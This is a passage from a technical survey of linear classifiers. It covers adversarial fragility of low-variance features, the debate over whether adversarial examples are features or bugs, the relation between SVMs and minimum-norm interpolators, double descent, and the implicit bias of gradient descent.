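Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means μ and -μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier assigns each input to the class that makes it more likely. The log of the ratio of the two densities is

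-½(x - μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x - μ) + ½(x + μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + μ) = 2xᵀΣ⁻¹μ,

because the terms quadratic in x cancel. The best rule is therefore linear, with w = Σ⁻¹μ and no offset. If Σ is diagonal with standard deviations s_r, coordinate r gets the weight μ_r/s_r², so halving a standard deviation quadruples the weight.

The score of an input from the positive class has mean and variance both equal to μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The error rate is therefore Φ(-√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

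With standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 and μ = (1, 0.02), the best weight vector is w = (1, 200), and μᵀΣ⁻¹μ = 1 + 4 = 5, which gives an error rate of 1.3%. The class means differ by only 0.04 in the second coordinate, but that is four standard deviations, compared with two in the first. Each class mean is 5/||w|| ≈ 0.025 from the boundary. Ignoring the second coordinate increases this distance to 1 but raises the error rate to 15.9%.

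Least squares gives the same direction with unlimited data, because its solution is (Σ + μμᵀ)⁻¹μ, a multiple of Σ⁻¹μ. Adding a ridge penalty λ||w||² to the average squared error changes the direction to (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ. The table shows each weight vector scaled so that its first entry is 1.

| Ridge penalty λ | Weight vector | Error rate | Distance from class mean to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 200) | 1.3% | 0.025 |
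| 0.0001 | (1, 100) | 1.7% | 0.030 |
| 0.001 | (1, 18) | 9.0% | 0.075 |
| 0.01 | (1, 2) | 14.9% | 0.47 |
| Second coordinate ignored | (1, 0) | 15.9% | 1 |

The first classifier is tilted almost 89 degrees from the line between the class means, but Tanay and Griffin would call this tilt type 1 because no linear rule is more accurate.

Adversarial risk is the expected error when each test input may move by up to a fixed distance in the worst direction. For a distance of 0.05, it is 98.7% for the most accurate classifier and 17.1% for the one that ignores the second coordinate. If an adversary shifts each input's second coordinate by 0.02 toward the other class, that coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, and any classifier, linear or not, errs on at least 15.9% of inputs. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) points out more generally that the most accurate classifier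 for a distribution may not be robust, and defines a separate optimum for each size of perturbation.

### Stable when refitted, fragile at test time

With 10,000 training points from these two classes, moving one training point by 0.02 rotates the least squares weight vector by less than a thousandth of a degree, by the earlier formula for dw. The boundary barely moves, yet a test perturbation of 0.025 carries a class mean across it. Collecting more data makes the rotation even smaller but does not change the size of the test perturbation needed to cross the boundary. An analyst who checks stability only by altering a few training points and refitting would miss this sensitivity to test perturbations.

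The stability doesn't extend to changes that affect the whole training set. Moving every training point vertically by 0.04 toward the other class reverses the vertical difference between the class means. A classifier refitted to the moved points has a weight vector along (1, -200) and misclassifies 91% of unaltered inputs.

### Predictive features in images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary image data contain many signals of this kind. The paper defines a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if the average of y f(x) is positive, where y is the label, +1 or -1. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary perturbs each input to make y f(x) as small as possible. Useful features that fail this second condition are called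 non-robust.

For a linear feature along a unit vector v, let m be half the distance between the class means and s the standard deviation of all the data along v. The feature's usefulness is its correlation with the label, m/s, and a perturbation of size ε reduces it to (m - ε)/s. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, m is at most s, so every linear feature with a standard deviation below ε is non-robust, however well it predicts the label. In the example, the fragile vertical coordinate has a usefulness of 0.89, compared with 0.71 for the horizontal one.

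The definition of a useful, non-robust feature does not by itself distinguish real signal from a boundary tilted by overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, citing Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), that a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one also counts as useful and non-robust. A tilted boundary fits that description.

Their theoretical analysis uses the same two normal classes. The fitted covariance defines a distance, the Mahalanobis distance √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which measures a step δ in standard deviations of the data. A vertical step of 0.01 in the example is as long by this measure as a horizontal step of 1, whereas an adversary limited by Euclidean distance pays a hundred times less for it. Ilyas and colleagues prove that if the adversary pays a price a for the size of a perturbation, each direction with variance s² adds

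(as²/(as² - 1))² - 1

to the loss, provided a is large enough for as² to exceed 1 in every direction. With a = 20,000, the vertical direction adds 3 and the horizontal one 0.0001. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all directions have equal variance, so that the two distances agree up to scale.

The class means do not appear in this formula. The loss measures how well a normal distribution fits the inputs, so a low-variance direction adds to the loss even if the classes have the same mean along that direction and the classifier gives it no weight. The theorem proves a mismatch between two distances, but whether that makes the classifier fragile depends on μ.

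A second theorem describes training against the adversary. The learner still finds the true means, but replaces Σ with

½Σ + τI + √(τΣ + ¼Σ²),

where τ is zero without an adversary and grows with the allowed perturbation. The result holds for small perturbations and for a slightly relaxed problem that approaches the original as the dimension grows. With τ = 0.01, the example's weight vector changes from (1, 200) to about (1, 1.8), close to the effect of a ridge penalty of 0.01 and with a similar loss of accuracy.

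### The relabelled-image experiment

To test whether real perturbations contain predictive information, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10. They altered each training image until the network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabeled the image with that class. Each alteration had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel value if spread evenly, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The images look unchanged to a person, so the new labels look wrong.

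They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. They repeated the experiment, with a length limit of 3, on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some classes from the much larger ImageNet photograph collection into nine.

| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
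| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is stronger evidence because the visible content of every training image belongs to the wrong class. A network that learned from visible content would assign each test image to the next class and score close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the network chose the next class for only 16.2% of test images. When Ilyas and colleagues built the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, and the new network chose the next class for 65.5% of test images and the correct class for 5.8%.

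They use this result to argue against boundary tilting. If a perturbation only exploited an accident of one network's boundary, a new network could not learn from it to recognise unseen images of the target class.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) offers another explanation for part of the result in the random-target version. The perturbations may also contain faint traces of robust features, which account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. This matters less when the target is always the next class, because the much stronger robust features of the original image then predict the wrong class.

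### The reply that some adversarial examples are "just bugs"

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained from different random starts. With perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 2.5, these attacks succeeded on the original network 99.3% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target. Networks trained on images with ordinary perturbations reached 33.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, while those trained on images with his perturbations reached 2.8%. The latter had learned from the visible content instead of the perturbations, and assigned 70.8% of test images to the next class.

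Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile signal. Images are all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule still classifies the images correctly when every pixel changes by up to 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Pixel changes of 0.01 were then enough to change its answer on almost all test images. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels, much as in Tanay and Griffin's toy problem.

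In a response published alongside Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that enough adversarial examples come from useful features that the problem would remain even if every bug were removed, not that all of them do. The two sides had proved that both kinds of adversarial example exist, those from useful features and those from bugs, but not how common each kind is.

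By relabelling the classes in the original experiment, Nakkiran also showed that altering every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 0.5, while keeping every label correct, can make the trained network predict the next class in a shifted order 43.7% of the time. This is analogous to reversing the vertical means in the Gaussian example.

### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

The features in these experiments are whatever a network computes, so they need not lie along low-variance directions of the pixels. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) projected CIFAR-10 images onto linear subspaces that contain only a tiny part of the variance. They could still train accurate classifiers on the projected images, which is some evidence that low-variance directions carry signal. No classifier restricted to those subspaces can be robust, because the images differ too little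 there.

Whether low-variance directions carry useful signal depends on the task. *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2026) cites Balestriero and LeCun's finding that classifiers of small natural photographs do better with the lowest-variance components of the pixels than with the highest. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza found the reverse in a similar comparison on six collections of handwriting in five languages. The high-variance components worked nearly as well as the full images, while the low-variance ones left the text illegible, even when both sets had the same total variance.

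Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the next class as the target. They then estimated how often each kind of adversarial example occurs. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from other random starts and compared the attack's effect on the copies' average output with the usual difference in output between images of the two classes. When each pixel value could change by up to 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of that difference, which suggests that these attacks exploited bugs in the attacked network. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%.

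However, agreement between copies is imperfect evidence of signal, because all the copies learn from the same images and can overfit them in the same way. For example, refitting a linear SVM to the same data always gives the same boundary, so every adversarial example would transfer, including those caused by a mislabelled point. The relabelling experiment avoids this problem because it measures accuracy on new images.

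Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest another interpretation of the relabelling result. Like Stevinson and colleagues, they attribute adversarial examples at least partly to overlapping features, where an attack on one feature works by activating many others. Those other features are themselves useful, so a new network can learn from them. Gorton and Lewis did not test this interpretation directly. In small models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, they found that vulnerability generally rises with overlap and that adversarial training reduces overlap. In a full-sized image network, they could measure overlap only indirectly and could not change it.

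Other work qualifies the claim that non-robust features are useful. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports natural, unperturbed test images on which these features mislead ordinary networks while robust networks answer correctly. It also summarises a 2023 objection that non-robust features help only when networks train on labels, and not under other ways of learning from images. That objection matters little for a classifier trained on labels, because its best accuracy may still depend on those features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds useful but fragile features in medical data as well.

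### Telling signal from overfitting

A fitted classifier may have a large weight on a low-variance direction because it has overfitted or because the direction carries signal. If it has overfitted, more data or stronger regularisation should remove the weight without reducing accuracy. If the direction carries signal, the weight should remain as data is added, and removing it through regularisation should reduce accuracy.

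In the Gaussian example, setting μ = (1, 0) removes the vertical signal. Least squares then gives the vertical coordinate a random weight of typical size 71/√n, compared with a horizontal weight of 0.5.

| Training points n | Vertical weight, no signal | Distance from class mean to boundary, no signal | Same distance, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 7 | 0.07 | about 0.025 |
| 10,000 | about 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.025 |
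| 1,000,000 | about 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.025 |

With 100 points, both boundaries run close to the class means. In the case without signal, the error rate does not reveal this, because it is 16.1% and the best possible is 15.9%. A ridge penalty of 0.01 divides the useless weight there by about 100 and lowers the error to 15.9%. In the case with signal, the same penalty raises the error from about 1.3% to about 15%.

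The test gives mixed results on networks. Early stopping removed the fragility on Nakkiran's black and white images without a trade-off, so overfitting had caused it. Crawford and colleagues examined sharpness-aware minimisation, a form of regularisation that favours weights whose small changes barely affect the loss. It cut the share of likely bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average Euclidean perturbation needed to manipulate features shared by the copies stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

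The two halves of the test can give conflicting results when several directions carry the same signal. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training also puts weight on a fragile coordinate. Removing that weight does not reduce accuracy, even though the coordinate is predictive and more data would not shrink its weight.

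The accuracy lost by removing a signal can also depend on the amount of training data. Prach and Lampert found that larger training sets reliably improved robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they prove that robust accuracy can require an enormous amount of data. In their construction, all coordinates but one are randomly +1 or -1, and the label is an arbitrary function of their pattern. The last coordinate is tiny and has the sign of the label. For a million training points, they use 26 large coordinates, which form about 67 million patterns. A rule that reads only the tiny coordinate is always right. But small perturbations can flip that coordinate's sign, so a robust learner has to know the label of each pattern, and with a million training points it does little better than guessing on average. After about 300 million training points, it would have seen about 99% of the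 patterns and could ignore the tiny coordinate with almost no loss of accuracy.

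## Whether margin maximisation and interpolation give different classifiers

In the two-point example, the SVM and the interpolator had nearly perpendicular weight vectors, but multiplying the vertical coordinate by 100 made the two classifiers identical. The two can also differ or coincide on larger data sets, depending mostly on the number of parameters per training point, and to a lesser extent on the input covariance and signal strength.

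### Equality and inequality constraints

When the boundary passes through the origin and the training points are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as points, both methods minimise ||w||. The interpolator must satisfy yᵢw·xᵢ = 1 for every i, while the hard-margin SVM must satisfy only yᵢw·xᵢ ≥ 1. Any vector that satisfies the equalities also satisfies the inequalities, so the SVM's weight vector is never longer than the interpolator's, and its margin 1/||w|| is never smaller.

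The two margins also determine the angle between the weight vectors. The SVM's vector is w_S = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with coefficients αᵢ that add up to ||w_S||². The interpolator's vector w_I gives every training point a score equal to its label, so

w_S·w_I = Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·w_I) = Σ αᵢ = ||w_S||².

Dividing by both lengths gives cos θ = ||w_S||/||w_I||, which is the interpolator's margin divided by the SVM's. In the two-point example the margins are 0.03 and 1.0, so the angle is about 88 degrees.

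When do the two solutions coincide? The interpolator is w_I = Σ βᵢxᵢ, where β = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. For the SVM, the optimality conditions without an offset require that w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ with no negative αᵢ, and that αᵢ = 0 wherever the score exceeds 1 in the correct direction. The interpolator has no such scores, so only the signs remain to be checked. Matching the two sums gives αᵢ = yᵢβᵢ, and this is the only possible match because the training points are linearly independent. The SVM and the interpolator therefore coincide exactly when

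yᵢ((XXᵀ)⁻¹y)ᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, prove the version with strict inequalities, in which every training point is a support vector with a positive coefficient. Muthukumar and colleagues had earlier proved one direction of this result.

In the two-point example, yᵢβᵢ is about 2,222 for A and -1,111 for B. Multiplying the vertical coordinate by 100 changes these values to 0.44 and 0.11, both positive.

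A negative value has a simple cause. Let sᵢ be the score that point i would get from the minimum-norm interpolator of the other n - 1 points, and let dᵢ be its distance from their span. Inverting XXᵀ in blocks gives

yᵢβᵢ = (1 - yᵢsᵢ)/dᵢ².

The value is negative if the other points already give point i a score above 1 in the correct direction. Interpolation requires reducing that score to exactly 1, while the SVM allows it to stay above 1. A alone gives B a score of about -2. B lies only 0.03 from the line through A and the origin, so changing its score to -1 requires a very large coefficient.

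### Random labels

Suppose the inputs have independent standard normal coordinates and the labels are coin tosses, so there is nothing to learn. Both margins then have exact formulas when n and p are large.

The interpolator puts every training point at distance 1/||w_I||, where ||w_I||² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Because the inputs have no preferred direction, 1/||w_I||² has the distribution of a chi-squared variable with p - n + 1 degrees of freedom, divided by n. Its mean is close to p/n - 1, so the distance is about

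√(p/n - 1).

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner derived the SVM's margin in 1988. She asked how many random points a linear classifier can separate with a margin κ, by calculating what fraction of all weight vectors succeeds. The largest possible κ solves

(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ) = p/n,

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) sets out the calculation for standard normal inputs, with κ as the geometric distance to the boundary. Gardner used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not a proof. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013) proves that her formula is an upper bound on the number of points, and *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013) describes the problem as essentially settled for margins of zero or more.

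A heuristic explains both formulas. For a weight vector w of length one, chosen without looking at the data, each point's distance on the correct side of the boundary, yᵢw·xᵢ, is a standard normal variable Z. An interpolator must bring every point to the same distance κ, which takes a correction of κ - Z, with mean square 1 + κ². An SVM must correct only the points with Z below κ, so its mean squared correction is the average of max(0, κ - Z)², which equals the left-hand side of Gardner's equation. Setting each mean square equal to p/n, the number of weights per point, gives the two formulas.

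Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019) make this kind of reasoning rigorous for Gaussian inputs in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*. Their result contains the same average squared shortfall, and it also covers coordinates with different variances and labels that depend on the inputs.

These formulas give the values in the table. The angle comes from the ratio of the margins, and the last column is Φ(κ), the share of points that the SVM has to correct and places exactly on its margin.

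| n/p | Interpolator's distance to every point | SVM's margin | Angle between them | Points on the SVM's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.3° | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 15° | 85% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 53° | 71% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 78° | 68% |
| 1.5 | no exact fit | 0.19 | – | 57% |
| 2 | no exact fit | 0 | – | 50% |

With ten parameters per data point, the two classifiers are practically the same. The angle between their weight vectors grows as n approaches p, and is more than 45 degrees at n = 0.99p. Comparing only the margins can miss this difference. At n = p/2, the margins differ by only 3%, but the weight vectors are already 15 degrees apart.

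The interpolator's distance to the training points shrinks to zero at n = p, where the smallest singular value is also close to zero. The SVM's margin is 0.47 there and falls smoothly through that point, so stability bounds that depend on the margin still apply. However, 0.47 is small compared with the typical input length of √p, at about 1.5% of that length when p = 1000.

### Where separability ends

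The SVM's critical point in this setting is n = 2p, where its margin reaches zero. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) recounts that Thomas Cover found this limit by a geometric argument in 1965, more than two decades before Gardner added the margin.

For any finite n, Cover's formula gives the exact probability that a boundary through the origin can separate n randomly labelled points in general position in p dimensions. It equals the probability of fewer than p heads in n - 1 fair coin tosses, which is one half at n = 2p. The probability of separation falls sharply around that point. With p = 1000, it is about 99% for 1,900 points and 1.5% for 2,100.

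Linear regression and classification have different thresholds because regression imposes equalities on w, while classification imposes inequalities. Montanari and colleagues point out that each equality confines w to a hyperplane, whereas each inequality only confines it to one side of a hyperplane. In general position, p hyperplanes meet in a single point, and adding one more usually leaves no solution, but many more than p half-spaces can still have a region in common.

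Real labels are not random, and signal raises the SVM's threshold. If a linear rule predicts the labels better than chance, the classes tend to remain separable beyond n = 2p, and if it predicts them perfectly, they remain separable for any n. For the perfectly separable case with standard normal inputs, Hsu and colleagues quote Buhot and Gordon's result that about 0.95p training points are support vectors when n is much larger than p. Least squares usually gives every point some influence, so the two methods differ in this regime too, although both may be stable there.

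### When every training point is a support vector

When all the training points become support vectors, the SVM equals the interpolator. Researchers call this support vector proliferation. Judging by the table, the ratio of parameters to training points, p/n, must grow with n for this to happen with random labels. At a fixed ratio, a fixed share of points, 1 - Φ(κ), lies beyond the margin, and these points are not support vectors. At p = 10n the share is 0.13%, so the expected number of points beyond the margin is 0.13 when n = 100 but 13 when n = 10,000.

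The required rate follows from the largest of n standard normal variables, which is about √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. All the points lie on the margin if κ exceeds this value, and since κ² is close to p/n when p is much larger than n, the condition is roughly

p > 2n log n.

This comes to about 920 parameters for 100 points, 13,800 for 1,000 points and 184,000 for 10,000 points.

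Muthukumar and colleagues showed that, for Gaussian inputs with equal variances, a number of parameters p well above n log n is enough to make every training point a support vector. Hsu and colleagues extended this to many other distributions. They also proved a partial converse, that if p grows only in proportion to n, the probability that some point is not a support vector does not shrink to zero. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, closed the gap by showing that growth of order n log n is necessary. For standard Gaussian inputs and labels fixed in advance, they also proved that the transition occurs at 2n log n and that its width is at most of order n√(log n).

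Ardeshir and colleagues then tested the threshold on six distributions, including uniform inputs, coin flips and the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. They generated 400 data sets at each combination of n and p, with up to about 100 points and 1,000 coordinates, and counted how often all the points were support vectors. The threshold was in the same place for all six distributions. The frequencies still differed between distributions at these sizes, but the results fitted a model in which the differences disappear as n grows.

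Whether the two classifiers coincide also depends on how one measures the length of w. In simulations, Ardeshir and colleagues found that an SVM that penalises the sum of the absolute weights needs many more parameters before every point becomes a support vector. They conjecture that the number needed grows faster than n log n, and cannot rule out exponential growth.

When the two classifiers coincide, every training point is a support vector, so moving any point can change the SVM, although with equal variances and p far above n the shared solution is still fairly stable. The test error bound that counts support vectors becomes useless, and Hsu and colleagues show that a standard margin bound is then at least one half, which is also too high to be useful. Even so, Muthukumar and colleagues prove that for some covariances the shared solution's classification error tends to zero, while its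 squared error is no better than that of always predicting zero.

### The role of covariance and signal

A count of parameters can mislead if a few directions contain most of the variance. Hsu and colleagues replace p with two effective dimensions. If the coordinates have variances λ₁, ..., λ_p, these are

d₂ = (Σ λⱼ)²/Σ λⱼ² and d_∞ = Σ λⱼ/max λⱼ.

Both d₂ and d_∞ equal p when all the variances are equal, and both shrink when some variances are much larger than others. The interpolator and the SVM coincide with high probability if d₂ is much larger than n and d_∞ is much larger than n log n. Muthukumar and colleagues had earlier needed d₂ to be much larger than n² log n and d_∞ to be much larger than n^(3/2) log n.

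The effect first appeared in an experiment by Muthukumar and colleagues with 32 evenly spaced points on a line and thousands of Fourier features (sines and cosines of increasing frequency). Hsu and colleagues revisit two versions with the same number of parameters. When the variance of the features fell as 1/i with frequency i, d₂ was about 108, d_∞ was about 22, and all 32 points were support vectors. When it fell as 1/i³, both dimensions were below 4, and only 18 points were support vectors. In the first version, d_∞ was well below n log n, which is 111, so all the points can be support vectors even when the theorem's condition isn't met.

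The formula for yᵢβᵢ shows how a dominant direction makes the two classifiers differ. In one example, 100 training points each have 10,000 independent normal coordinates, more than ten times the threshold of 920, and each label is the sign of the point's first coordinate. If every coordinate has variance 1, the interpolator fitted to 99 of the points gives the left-out point a score with a typical size of about 0.1. None of these scores comes near 1, so the SVM and the interpolator coincide.

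If the first coordinate has variance 1,000 instead, the total variance is only 11 times the largest one, so d_∞ is 11. The interpolator of the other 99 points gives a left-out point a score of roughly 0.72 times its first coordinate, measured in standard deviations. About one point in six has a first coordinate more than 1.38 standard deviations from zero, and so gets a score above 1 in the correct direction. Interpolating these points too requires reducing their scores to 1, so the two classifiers differ.

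If the labels on the same stretched data were random, the left-out scores would stay near 0.1 and the classifiers would coincide again. A high-variance direction therefore makes the classifiers differ when it helps to predict the label. The theorem by Hsu and colleagues covers labels that depend on the inputs in any way, so conditions on covariance alone have to allow for this case.

In *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020) study two normal classes with means η and -η, using n training points in p dimensions. They prove that, for equal variances of 1, the SVM and interpolating solutions coincide with high probability if p exceeds both 10n log n + n - 1 and a constant times n√(log 2n) ||η||, where ||η|| is the signal strength. In simulations with 1,500 coordinates and up to 150 points, the share of support vectors fell as the class means moved apart. Well-separated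 classes contain many points that are easy to classify, and the SVM can leave those beyond its margin.

Kernel methods need a separate argument because they may compute thousands of heavily dependent features from a single input. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two classifiers can coincide for kernels with bounded, dependent features, including Fourier features. The paper also gives cases with independent features where the classifiers coincide and the interpolator predicts well even when measured by squared error.

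### Data piling

An interpolator gives all training points of one class the same score, so they project to a single point along w. This is called complete data piling. Carmichael and Marron report Ahn and Marron's result that directions of complete data piling exist when p is at least n - 1 and the data are in general position. There are infinitely many such directions. The maximal data piling direction is the one that puts the two piles furthest apart.

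It is also the direction of the minimum-norm interpolator with an offset. If the length of w is chosen so that the piles have scores of +1 and -1, the distance between them is 2/||w||. Placing them as far apart as possible therefore means finding the shortest w that satisfies w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i. Carmichael and Marron give the explicit solution, up to scale, as

w = Σ̂⁺(x̄₊ - x̄₋),

where x̄₊ and x̄₋ are the class means and Σ̂⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the covariance matrix of all the training data. The pseudoinverse divides by the variance along each direction in which the data vary at all, so a small difference between the class means along a low-variance direction can dominate w. If p is below n - 1, the same formula gives Fisher's discriminant.

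Carmichael and Marron prove that the hard-margin SVM has this direction exactly when some complete data piling direction also joins a point in one class's convex hull to a point in the other's. This corresponds to the earlier sign condition with an offset, because a vector between the hulls is a difference of two averages with nonnegative weights.

If no such direction exists, only the SVM's support vectors pile up, and the other points lie at varying distances beyond the margin. The extent of data piling can therefore vary for an SVM. In the random-label table, the pile contains 85% of the points at n = p/2 and 68% at n = 0.99p.

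### Where test error peaks

The two thresholds can be seen in test error. *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (Kini and Thrampoulidis, 2020) compares least squares with logistic regression, which minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(-yᵢw·xᵢ)). The inputs are Gaussian, and the fitted model sees only the first p coordinates. For least squares, the threshold is always at n = p. For logistic loss, it is the number of points at which the classes stop being separable. In the paper's models, this number is greater than 2p and depends on the strength of the signal. The hinge loss of the SVM has the same threshold, because a linear classifier can bring it to zero only if the classes are separable.

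Their formulas show what happens to the direction of the least squares classifier at n = p. Let ρ be the length of the random error in w divided by the length of its correct part, and let a be the squared correlation between the label and the best linear score. With more points than parameters,

ρ² = ((1 - a)/a) × p/(n - p).

A similar formula with p - n in the denominator applies when there are fewer points than parameters. As n approaches p from either side, ρ grows without limit. The weight vector then points in an essentially random direction, and the error rate tends to 50%.

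The next table shows what these formulas give in the limit where the labels become noiseless and the model's inputs include every relevant coordinate. In that limit, a is 2/π and the error rate is arctan(ρ)/π.

| n/p | Error rate of least squares |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 38% |
| 0.99 | 46% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 10 | 8% |

Between n = p/2 and n = p, adding data makes the interpolating classifier worse, even though a linear rule can label every input correctly. At n = p, the corresponding calculation for the hard-margin SVM, which replaces the full squared correction with the average squared shortfall, gives an error rate of about 27%. The two classifiers' error rates differ only because the SVM allows scores above 1.

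Whether the SVM's test error peaks at its own threshold depends on the data. Montanari and colleagues simulated SVMs with 800 coordinates of equal variance and found that error fell steadily as they added training points, up to the number at which the classes stopped being separable. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019), however, finds double descent for logistic loss as the model gains features, with a cusp whose position depends on the data. Montanari and colleagues explain that a second descent is less certain here than in regression because squared error can become infinite at the threshold and must then fall, while classification error is bounded and may keep rising.

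Kini and Thrampoulidis found cases in which least squares beats logistic regression when the best p is chosen for each method. The error of logistic regression varied less with p, though, which matters when the best value is unknown. Muthukumar and colleagues cite a 2002 comparison by Rifkin, who concluded that regularised least squares and SVMs perform about equally well on a wide range of problems. That agrees with the theory, since a ridge penalty removes the peak that separates the two methods near n = p.

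### What gradient descent finds

Analysts often fit linear classifiers by gradient descent on logistic loss, without explicitly maximising a margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of w still converges to that of the hard-margin SVM if the classes are separable. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), this limit does not depend on the starting point, or on the step size if it is small enough.

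The reason lies in the tail of the loss. Once w separates the classes, lengthening it always lowers the loss, so w grows without limit and never reaches a minimum. For a large score m = yᵢw·xᵢ, the loss is close to exp(-m), and each step adds to w approximately a multiple of

Σ exp(-yᵢw·xᵢ) yᵢxᵢ.

As w grows, the points with the lowest scores come to dominate this sum. If one point scores 10 and another 20, the first counts about 22,000 times as much, and doubling w raises the ratio to nearly 500 million. In the long run, w is a positively weighted sum of the points closest to the boundary, and the others contribute almost nothing. These are the SVM's optimality conditions. Squared error, by contrast, penalises a score of 20 more heavily than a score of 10, and gradient descent on it from zero leads to the minimum-norm interpolator.

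The choice of loss makes no difference to the final boundary when the number of parameters p is well above 2n log n, the variances are equal and the signal is moderate. When p is close to n, however, the choice can rotate the weight vector by tens of degrees.

Soudry and colleagues also show that convergence is extremely slow, because the error in direction shrinks only logarithmically as the loss falls. Reducing the loss from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ roughly halves the error, and halving it again requires a loss of 10⁻¹². Since the loss is inversely proportional to the number of steps, the second halving takes about a million times as many steps as all the training before it. A classifier trained for a realistic time may therefore still differ appreciably from the SVM.

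Stopping gradient descent early can be an advantage because the hard-margin solution it approaches can be steeply tilted, as it was on Tanay and Griffin's partly corrupted images. The first step from w = 0 goes along Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is the nearest-centroid direction when the classes are of equal size. A soft-margin SVM with a tiny C has the same direction, and further training changes w much as raising C would.

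## Whether adding parameters beyond the threshold removes the sensitivity

When p is far above n, the SVM and the interpolator often coincide. In the earlier Gaussian estimates, moving one training point turns w far less when p is well above n than at n = p, which suggests that this shared solution is more stable to training perturbations. Researchers disagree about how stable it is to test perturbations. Most of their results concern regression, where error is the squared difference between label and score, and some do not carry over to classification.

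### Adversarial risk from prediction error and the length of w

Let e = y - w·x be the error of a linear regression on a new input. A test perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε changes the score by some amount between -ε||w|| and ε||w||. An attacker can reach either end by moving x parallel to w, and will pick the end that makes the error larger. The worst squared error is therefore (|e| + ε||w||)², and the adversarial risk is

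E(|e| + ε||w||)² = R + 2ε||w|| E|e| + ε²||w||²,

where R is the ordinary expected squared error. Since E|e| lies between 0 and √R, the adversarial risk lies between R + ε²||w||² and (√R + ε||w||)², which is at most twice as large. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, use these bounds to split the problem in two. Anything known about R and ||w|| separately gives the adversarial risk to within a factor of two. If e is normally distributed with mean zero, E|e| equals √(2R/π) and the formula is exact.

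Ribeiro and Schön take both quantities from earlier work by Hastie and co-workers. Suppose the inputs have independent coordinates of variance 1, the true weights have squared length S, and the labels contain noise of variance ν. For large n and p with p above n, the minimum-norm interpolator has

R = S(1 - n/p) + νn/(p - n) + ν,

||w||² = Sn/p + νn/(p - n).

When p < n, least squares gives R = ν + νp/(n - p) and ||w||² = S + νp/(n - p). The table uses S = 2, ν = 1 and ε = 2, as in one of Ribeiro and Schön's simulations, and assumes normal errors.

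| p/n | Ordinary squared error | Squared length of w | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 21.8 |
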